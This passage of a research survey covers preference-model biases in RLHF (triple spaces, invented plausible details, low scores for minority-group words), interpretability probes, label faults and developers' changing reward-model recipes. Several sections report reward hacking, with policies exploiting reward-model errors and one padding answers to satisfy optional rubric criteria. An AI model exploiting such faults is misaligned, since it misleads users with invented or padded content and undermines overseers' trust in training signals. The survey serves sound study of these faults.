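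*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five strong preference models still had length bias and also favoured flattery and overconfident answers. It also found two new problems, a preference for the style of particular language models and sensitivity to the order of answers. A simple linear correction inside the model reduced the simpler biases without making its scores worse overall, but it worked less well on others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects optimisation pressure, which may cause a policy to exploit another bias.

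### Scoring every one-word answer

Testing a preference model for length bias can't reveal a bias against a group of people. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk et al., 2025) avoided choosing which biases to test for by having ten leading open preference models score every possible one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored its whole vocabulary, which is about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

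Two models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The one built on Gemma put "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top and gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. The other, built on Llama, put "freedom" first and fragments of computer code near the bottom. Both also gave very low scores to words for minority groups, such as "blacks" in the first model and "homosexuals" in the second.

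A low score for such a word is hard to interpret because no group of people is a natural answer to the question. Christian and colleagues therefore compared the models' rankings with 1.8 million human choices from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things, people or concepts to rank higher. Among more than 7,000 items, "Black people" ranked about 203rd with visitors and 6,591st on average with the models. The visitors don't represent the general population, but the gap is very large. Christian and colleagues think the models learn to penalise the words themselves because training data often mentions these groups in harmful answers that annotators rejected. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the training data.

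The models also disagreed with each other. Two models put a pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time, while a model's order matched that of the website's visitors about 65% of the time. The top-ranked item was "Unconditional love" for five models, "Sports bra" for one, and the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach" for ArmoRM, the model with 19 named scores. Developers therefore can't assume that two preference models with similar benchmark scores will reward the same things.

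The models tended to score common words higher than rare ones. When the question asked for the "best" thing, all ten models showed this effect, but only two still did after the researchers adjusted for how positive each word was. When it asked for the "worst" thing, eight models showed the effect even after this adjustment. Language models learn to predict common words, so Christian and colleagues suspect that some of this preference comes from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) followed up with controlled training experiments and concluded that preference models inherit some of their values from pretraining.

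With "greatest" in the question, the models' scores distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones. With "worst", the pattern reversed on average, but the reversal was clear in only five models. The researchers point out that annotators normally choose the better answer rather than the worse one, which might make a preference model less sensitive to differences between bad answers.

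This method can find faults that nobody suspected, since it tests the whole vocabulary. But real answers are rarely one word long, and a model that gives "homosexuals" a low score might still score a good paragraph about gay rights highly. The researchers also searched for short sequences of tokens with extreme scores, and some of the lowest-scoring sequences for both "greatest" and "worst" contained "Jews". They didn't try to correct any of these biases, and they leave open how far a trained policy would learn them.

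### Automated searches

Full-length answers are too numerous to test exhaustively, so Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models propose what to test. They searched for faults in the 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, using synthetic prompts on 20 topics. The search works as follows:

1. Several language models answer the prompts, and the preference model scores the answers.
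2. Another language model reads the answers and scores, and proposes attributes that might explain the high scores.
3. A language model rewrites answers to add or remove each attribute, changing as little else as possible.
4. The program keeps the attributes that look most promising, meaning that they raise the score or that a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dislikes them.
5. A language model proposes variations on these, and the program repeats steps 3 to 5.

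The table shows how a typing error in one of the sampled answers led to the search's strangest result, on questions about politics.

| Round | Attribute | Average change in score | Judge's win rate for the version with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

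A difference of 0.41 corresponds to a 60% chance that people prefer the version with triple spaces. Few people would have thought to test for this, and the initial proposals didn't include it. The bias appeared on most but not all topics that involve ordinary conversation.

More worryingly, the search also found that the preference model rewarded invented quotations from officials in answers to questions about events that never happened. Wang and colleagues then tested a broader attribute, false but plausible details about the event. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 on average, equivalent to a 93% chance that the preference model would prefer the version with them, but the judge favoured that version only 16% of the time. The same preference model led RewardBench 2 and scored 84.6 on its facts category, so a good benchmark result did not rule out this fault.

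The search produced 17 candidates on seven topics. Ten passed a final test on new prompts, in which three language models did the rewriting. This is good evidence that the attributes themselves affect the score, though a rewrite can always change something else too. Some biases appear only on certain topics. On a broad mixture of prompts, bold type was the only one of seven formatting features that raised the score, but on requests for how-to guides, lists also raised it.

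The researchers also tested whether the first stage of the search misses biases. They added artificial biases to a preference model's scores and checked whether the language model proposed them. It often did, even when the bias was weak compared with random noise. But it could only propose attributes that some of the sampled answers had, and it did best when many of the answers had them and many didn't. The search also can't find a bias that the judge shares, because an attribute counts as a bias only if the judge disfavors it.

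*RewardExplainer* uses human preferences as the reference instead. It starts with 50 pairs of answers per preference model and keeps an explanation only if the model's preference differed from people's and edits to both answers change the scores as predicted. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) uses the preference model itself to find answers it misjudges, also without a list of suspected attributes. But this kind of search finds individual failures, and someone still has to work out what they have in common.

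Wang and colleagues did not train a policy, and they note that a policy may never learn some of these biases. Triple spaces are so rare in ordinary writing that a policy might not produce them often enough to be rewarded for them. Invented details are a greater risk, since language models already produce them.

### Looking inside the model

Early work on interpreting learned reward models used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect a model's output. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) applied them to models that predict rewards in simple games. These models learned from the true reward instead of human comparisons, which should have made their task easier.

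In one game, an agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal block. The saliency map suggested that the model's predictions depended only on the picture after the agent's move, not on where the goal had been before it. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the model had learned to give 1 point whenever no goal was visible, because the agent covers the goal when it reaches it. They confirmed this with artificial pictures. When they removed the goal, the model predicted a reward close to 1, and when they added a second goal, it predicted about 0 for an agent that had just reached the first.

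The learned rule was clearly wrong, yet a policy trained with it did about as well as one trained with the true reward, even in a version of the game with two goals. In the Atari game Seaquest, the model relied mainly on the score display. Removing the display made its predictions much noisier, but a policy trained on those predictions earned 540 points, compared with 934 for a policy trained with the true reward. With the display, the two policies earned 712 and 1,746 points.

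Michaud and colleagues warn that a large change in a model's output may not affect the policy at all. Multiplying every reward by 10, for example, doesn't change which behaviour is best, whereas a tiny change that swaps the best and second-best outcomes can alter the policy completely. Inspection can also miss faults and give developers "a false sense of security". Atrey, Clary and Jensen had similarly concluded in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) that saliency maps for game-playing agents are a tool for exploration rather than explanation.

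Probing tests whether a model's internal values contain a particular kind of information. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, froze existing preference models and trained a simple classifier on the internal values from which each model computes its score. The classifier predicted whether an answer was harmless, helpful, correct, coherent, complex or verbose. No preference model did best on all six. The complexity test may not be very informative, because five models scored exactly 90.9%, which suggests that their classifiers often gave the most common label.

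A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the score depends on it. To link the two, the researchers trained ten preference models and used each to train a policy. On every quality, probe accuracy correlated above 0.8 with the policy's win rate. But the preference models differed mainly in how much training data they had, and more data probably improves both measures.

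They also used the internal values to decide which scores to trust. During policy training, they discarded answers whose internal values were far from all the typical patterns for the six qualities. The resulting policy won 62.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, compared with 57% for ordinary training and 54% when they discarded the same number of answers at random. This is one of the few cases where looking inside a preference model led to a better policy. However, the method works more like an uncertainty estimate than an explanation, because it detects unfamiliar answers without identifying what is wrong with them. Probing also can't reveal a fault nobody suspected, because researchers must choose the qualities in advance.

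Sparse autoencoders remove that restriction because they learn their own list of features from a model's internal activations. Zhang and colleagues built a sparse autoencoder into their preference model, but researchers can also train one on a finished model.

In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) looked for the features that most raised or lowered the score of a 7-billion-parameter preference model. One feature lowered the score of answers containing web addresses. In the comments, a reader accepted that the features had passed the causal tests but called them "very superficial". Such a finding can still be useful, since a policy that learned to avoid web addresses might leave out helpful links. Sparse features can also improve tests that rewrite answers, according to another comment. For example, someone who shortens an answer to test for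 length bias might also remove the final full stop, and the features can reveal that the edit changed something else the model rewards.

*SAFER* (2025) looks for safety-related features and tests them by using them to corrupt or clean the training data. This is a stronger test than giving a feature a convincing name, but the search starts from a concern developers already have. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy also tried sparse autoencoders when looking for unknown faults. They found them "not as fruitful" as their main method, but they think the approach is worth pursuing.

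### Faults in the labels

A preference model can reward the wrong thing because it failed to learn its data accurately or because the data was flawed. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for flaws in the data by analysing the comparisons directly. They apply a sparse autoencoder to the text of the answers and describe in plain words the features that predict which answer people choose. They also distinguish between what a dataset can measure and what its annotators prefer. For example, if the two answers to a prompt never differ in humour, researchers can't tell from the choices whether people like jokes.

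*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the work, covered six widely used datasets. In each, five to ten simple concepts, such as writing several paragraphs with headers, accounted for much of what could be predicted about people's choices. If so, a preference model that rewards headers may simply have learned that preference from its annotators.

The full study found that datasets can contradict each other. Reddit users prefer jokes and informal language, while the annotators of Anthropic's conversations and PRISM prefer answers without them. A developer who combines these datasets without recording where each comparison came from creates the hidden context that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe.

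The most serious finding is that Chatbot Arena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. A preference model trained on these votes would learn the same preference, and learning it would raise the model's accuracy on held-out votes. Inspecting the model could reveal this preference but not whether the labels or the training had caused it. Movva and colleagues changed the labels of the harmful examples, which improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance. This result supports their diagnosis that the labels were the cause, and shows that a developer can act on it.

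### Are preference models easier to understand than policies?

In 2018, Leike and colleagues expected preference models to be easier to interpret and debug than policies, so that developers could learn what an agent was trying to achieve by studying the preference model alone. Michaud and colleagues compare this to riding through an unfamiliar city, where a passenger can't predict each turn the driver will take to the airport but knows where the car will end up. They also expect preference models' advantage to grow, because agents will become more capable while human goals stay about as complicated as they are now.

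A preference model is easier to test than a policy because it can score any answer, including answers that a policy would almost never write. Christian and colleagues tried a similar one-word test on trained policies, using the probability of each token, and mostly got common words such as "The" and "A". Developers who train a policy directly on comparisons have no separate scoring model to inspect.

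There is much less evidence that a preference model is easier to understand from the inside. Today's preference models are large language models, often as big as the policies trained with them, and they keep tendencies from pretraining that are unrelated to human goals. Most of the faults, such as the low scores for minority groups and the higher scores for triple spaces, were found by testing outputs. None of these studies had people look for the same fault in a preference model and in a policy trained with it, so the 2018 comparison remains largely untested.

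Knowing what a preference model rewards is also not enough to predict what a policy will learn from it, as the 2020 experiments showed. Few of the later studies trained a policy after correcting a fault. Singhal and colleagues did, with mixed results. The automated search's failure to produce candidates on 13 of its 20 topics is even harder to interpret, because the preference model could still have faults there that didn't appear in the sampled answers or that the judge shared.

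## Which properties have developers adopted or dropped?

When Lambert listed the four properties after GPT-4's release, he said they were absent because they didn't visibly improve the finished product. Developers' technical reports now allow a partial check of that explanation. In a few cases, a company says it removed a method and explains why. More often, it describes a replacement or stops mentioning the method. An unmentioned method may still be in use, because companies publish only part of what they do. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert points out that outsiders don't even know how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI.

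### Meta dropped a loss term but kept the labels

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta asked annotators which of two answers they preferred and also how strongly, on a four-level scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". It then changed the loss so that a stronger preference required a larger gap between the scores:

loss = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen) + m))

Here m is a margin that grows with the strength of the preference. Suppose the model scores the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, and it falls back to 0.31 only when the gap between the scores widens to 2.0. The Bradley-Terry formula turns a gap of 1.0 into a probability of 73% and a gap of 2.0 into 88%, so scores trained with a margin no longer convert directly into probabilities.

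Meta found that the margin improved the helpfulness model's accuracy, especially on pairs whose answers clearly differed. The finished model was also most accurate on those pairs, ranking 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs correctly, compared with 54.7% of the pairs in the lowest category.

A year later Meta removed the margin, citing "diminishing improvements after data scaling" (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Annotators still recorded four levels of preference strength, but Meta trained the preference model only on pairs where the chosen answer was rated "better" or "significantly better". This excluded the close calls, from which the model might have learned when to be unsure.

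Anthropic's annotators used an eight-point scale in 2022, but according to Lambert, the company reduced their answers to a win or loss for training. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), concludes that training on the size of a preference never became standard.

Llama 2 also had two preference models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because Meta expected a single model to struggle where the two conflict. The reward was the helpfulness score unless Meta had tagged the prompt as one that might draw an unsafe answer or the safety score was below 0.15. In those cases, the reward was the safety score. In one of Meta's examples, an answer explaining how people set up a Ponzi scheme scores 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. Its reward is 0.21 if the prompt is tagged and 0.98 if it isn't. Meta rescaled these values before training. The 0.15 threshold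 alone caught only 55% of unsafe answers.

Using two models helped more on helpfulness than on safety. The helpfulness model beat the safety model by 63.2% to 56.2% on helpfulness comparisons, while the safety model led by only 64.5% to 62.8% on safety comparisons. For Llama 3, Meta describes a single preference model covering all capabilities and doesn't explain the change. One possible reason is that a second model may not have been worth training once the first was large enough. In experiments at Anthropic, Bai and colleagues found that a preference model trained mainly on helpfulness or mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other quality. But one model could learn both, and larger models were much less sensitive to the mix of data.

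### Nvidia and DeepSeek replaced single scores with judges

Nvidia's early preference models, trained on *HelpSteer* and *HelpSteer2*, scored each attribute separately. The company then added comparisons to *HelpSteer2* and turned to Bradley-Terry models. It subtitled its paper on the comparisons "Complementing ratings with preferences", presenting them as an addition to the ratings, so the change is weak evidence that attribute scores had failed.

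Nvidia did give a reason for its next change, to a generative judge. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies as showing that such judges generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and are harder for a policy to exploit. Nvidia trained a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters as the judge. In both *Nemotron 3 Nano* and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the judge reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them. The evidence for better generalisation is more mixed than Nvidia's summary suggests, since DeepSeek-GRM beat a comparable scalar model only on harmlessness.

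In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia reports that more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the preference model, particularly a smaller one, and that generative judges reduce the problem but leave substantial failures. Nvidia responded by building a new judge from Nemotron 3 Ultra itself, which has 550 billion parameters. Judges appeal to developers in large part because a developer that improves its language model can build a better judge from it without any new research on preference models.

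These judges take a lot of compute to run. If a policy writes 16 answers to a prompt and the judge compares every pair, as in Nemotron-Cascade 2, each prompt takes 120 judgements. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), Nvidia compared each answer only with a fixed answer from another model, Gemma 4, which would take 16 judgements for the same 16 answers. It also penalised long reasoning when training the judge. Running an ensemble of such judges would use up most of the compute these changes save.

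DeepSeek avoided neural preference models in the reasoning training of its R1 model in 2025 because of reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward. It used rewards that a program can check, but many tasks have no checkable answer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says the company no longer uses the scalar preference models, trained on extensive human annotation, that such tasks traditionally required. Instead, the policy itself scores answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judging. DeepSeek reports that this method needs only a small, varied set of human labels and produces highly robust scores.

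Reward hacking is still a concern with this design. When the same network is both policy and judge, it probably brings the same mistaken beliefs to both roles, so a high score is weaker evidence of quality than one from an independent judge. The design also removes the separate preference model, which Leike and colleagues hoped to study to learn what an agent was trying to achieve.

Scalar models are still in use. *Rufus-Air*, from September 2026, uses one from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, partly because it is openly available and other teams can reproduce the result. During training, the model had trouble consistently judging the complex instructions in Nvidia's HelpSteer3 dataset. The final run used prompts from Anthropic's 2022 conversations, where the answers are much shorter.

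### Developers write the principles

Developers have adopted user-tunability more clearly than the other properties, but mainly for their own use. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia replaced its plain judge with one that follows written principles, an approach its researchers had tested in *RLBFF*. Nvidia used the principles to guide how the policy behaves on subjects such as safety and its own identity.

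The report on Nemotron 3 Ultra shows the practical advantage more clearly. Nvidia trained the model for chat in several rounds. After each round, it tested the policy for weaknesses and collected data aimed at them. Because the judge follows principles, Nvidia could change what it rewarded in the next round without retraining the judge.

Users cannot change these principles, because the policy learns from them before its release. None of these recipes describes a personal preference model either. They train one policy for everybody, and scores that differ between people are of little use to that policy unless it knows who is asking. Even OpenAI's GPT-4o update apparently learned from the pooled ratings of all users.

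Nvidia has also changed how it combines scores for several criteria. The judge for Nemotron 3 Ultra scored answers on each principle and then overall, but only the overall scores were used as the reward. Nemotron 3.5 uses the average of the scores for the separate rubrics. The separate scores show the developer which criterion lowered the reward, but in the average, high scores for clarity and tone can hide a serious inaccuracy. Nvidia gives no reason for the change, even though *Rubrics as Rewards* found that one holistic score worked better. Nemotron 3.5 Super scored 52.7 on Nvidia's internal chat test, compared with 34.3 for the much larger Ultra, but too many other parts of the training differed to attribute the improvement to averaging.

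The choice of criteria can matter as much as how a developer combines them. In the instruction-following stage of *Rufus-Air*, the rubrics cover only what an answer must contain. When the developers added criteria for optional content, about ten per prompt, the policy learned to write long, redundant answers that satisfied as many of them as possible.

Nvidia and DeepSeek use judges that write out their reasoning, but neither gives interpretability as the purpose. The judges' training also does little to make the written reasons honest. Nvidia rewards its judge for predicting the right scores and ranking. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), which describes a similar judge, checks the final scores and extracted facts but deliberately leaves the reasoning unsupervised. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, training a judge only on its verdicts made its reasons agree less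 with those of experts.

### Handling unreliable scores without measuring uncertainty

None of these recipes describes lowering a reward because several preference models disagree about it. The developers' reports don't show that they ever adopted such ensembles, so it would be wrong to say they dropped them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may use ensembles without saying so.

The nearest equivalent is weight averaging, which discards the disagreement between models. For Llama 3, Meta averaged the weights of preference models trained with different data or settings. It also averaged models at other stages of training, so it probably saw this as a general way to get a better model.

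Meta combined ratings from two models when it selected training examples for Llama 3. One was the preference model, and the other was an earlier version of Llama 3 that rated examples on a short scale. Their ratings often differed. Meta kept examples that either model rated highly, rather than only those that both did, because this found more of the good ones.

Developers can also use several models only to train a single judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* has several leading language models score each training answer and takes the median for every criterion, so one model's mistake has little effect. The judge then learns from the medians. This avoids running several models during policy training, but the judge doesn't learn where the models disagreed.

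For Nemotron 3.5, Nvidia used a confidence threshold when collecting demonstrations of video analysis. A language model checked whether free-form answers meant the same as the reference answers, and Nvidia kept an example only if the model reported a confidence of at least 0.90. This filter concerns correctness rather than preference, and it relies on stated confidence, which Tian and colleagues found to be too high in judges. Nvidia also rewards its policies for declining to answer when they are unsure. That may make them better at expressing uncertainty, but it doesn't show when the preference model is wrong.

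*Rufus-Air* limits the influence of unreliable scores instead. It trains with the preference model last, so the policy has less time to exploit that model's errors. An earlier stage teaches the policy to search the web and uses a language-model judge that sometimes gives the same answer different grades. Standard GRPO amplifies this noise because it divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. If 15 of 16 answers tie and the other scores higher, the higher answer's advantage is 3.75 whether it leads by 1.0 or 0.1. Without the division, its advantage would be 0.94 or 0.09, respectively.

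The developers compared the two versions, and the one without the division did better at every matching point in training, with held-out scores of 55.8 to 64.8 compared with 49.7 to 58.7. Pan and colleagues address a similar problem by predicting how noisy each score is. Removing the division is much simpler and takes no extra computation, but it doesn't distinguish reliable large gaps from unreliable ones.

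### New labels instead of better transfer

Developers have mostly dealt with changes in the policy by collecting new comparisons. Meta warns in its Llama 2 report that a preference model can quickly become less accurate when the policy's answers change, so the company collected comparisons of the latest policy's answers before each new round of training. Anthropic updated its preference models and policies about once a week in 2022, and Meta ran six rounds for Llama 3.

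Meta also collected comparisons in several languages for Llama 3, about 5% of the total, instead of relying entirely on transfer from English. For these languages, a separate check made sure that answers were in the right language and script before the preference model chose among them.

New human labels are expensive. Lambert says a fairly small contract costs about $500,000 and a typical one delivers data weekly for six weeks. Many new teams avoid this expense by using AI feedback or an existing preference model.

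Developers have also trained preference models on cheap public data. Llama 2's preference data included about a million pairs from Stack Exchange, more than a third of the total before Meta sampled from it. Meta mixed public data with its own comparisons instead of training on it in a separate stage. It saw no harm from this and kept the public data in the hope that the preference model would generalise better and be harder to exploit.

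Anthropic used a separate stage of preference model pre-training in its 2021 experiments and for its 2022 assistant. Wang and colleagues revived the idea at Alibaba in 2025 with WorldPM, and they describe Anthropic's work as one of the few earlier attempts to use forum votes at scale. It is unclear whether either company still uses this stage, but WorldPM's success in Alibaba's own training pipeline is good evidence that the method still worked.

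Two later developments have probably reduced the need for it. A generative judge starts with much of its language model's knowledge of good answers, so it may gain less from forum votes. Programs also check a large share of the work now. In the final training of Nemotron 3.5 Super, several specialised models teach one policy, and the model trained on human preferences handles 20% of the prompts in the first stage and 30% in the second. A better preference model directly improves only that share, so developers have less reason to spend money on refining it.

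### The record by property

In the table, "none given" and "none documented" refer only to the recipes discussed here.

| Property | Method | Last documented use | Status | Stated reason for change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Larger score gap for stronger preferences | Meta, 2023 | Dropped | Diminishing gains with more data |
| Uncertainty | Averaging the weights of several preference models | Meta, 2024 | Later use unknown | None given |
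| Uncertainty | Lower reward where an ensemble disagrees | None documented | – | – |
| Uncertainty | Filtering data by a judge's stated confidence | Nvidia, October 2026 | In use | – |
| Transfer | Pre-training on forum votes | Anthropic, 2022; Alibaba, 2025 | Later use unknown | None given |
| Transfer | New human comparisons for new policies | Nvidia, October 2026 | In use | – |
| Transfer | Single-score preference models | *Rufus-Air*, September 2026 | In use there; replaced by judges at Nvidia and DeepSeek | Nvidia: judges generalise better and are harder to exploit. DeepSeek: scalar models need extensive human annotation |
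| User-tunability | Separate helpfulness and safety models | Meta, 2023 | No longer mentioned | None given |
| User-tunability | Judges that follow written principles or rubrics | Nvidia, October 2026 | In use by developers | – |
| User-tunability | Personal preference models | None documented | – | – |
| Interpretability | Separate attribute scores | Nvidia, 2024 | Replaced by Bradley-Terry models | None given |
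| Interpretability | Average of separate rubric scores | Nvidia, October 2026 | In use; replaced one overall score | None given |
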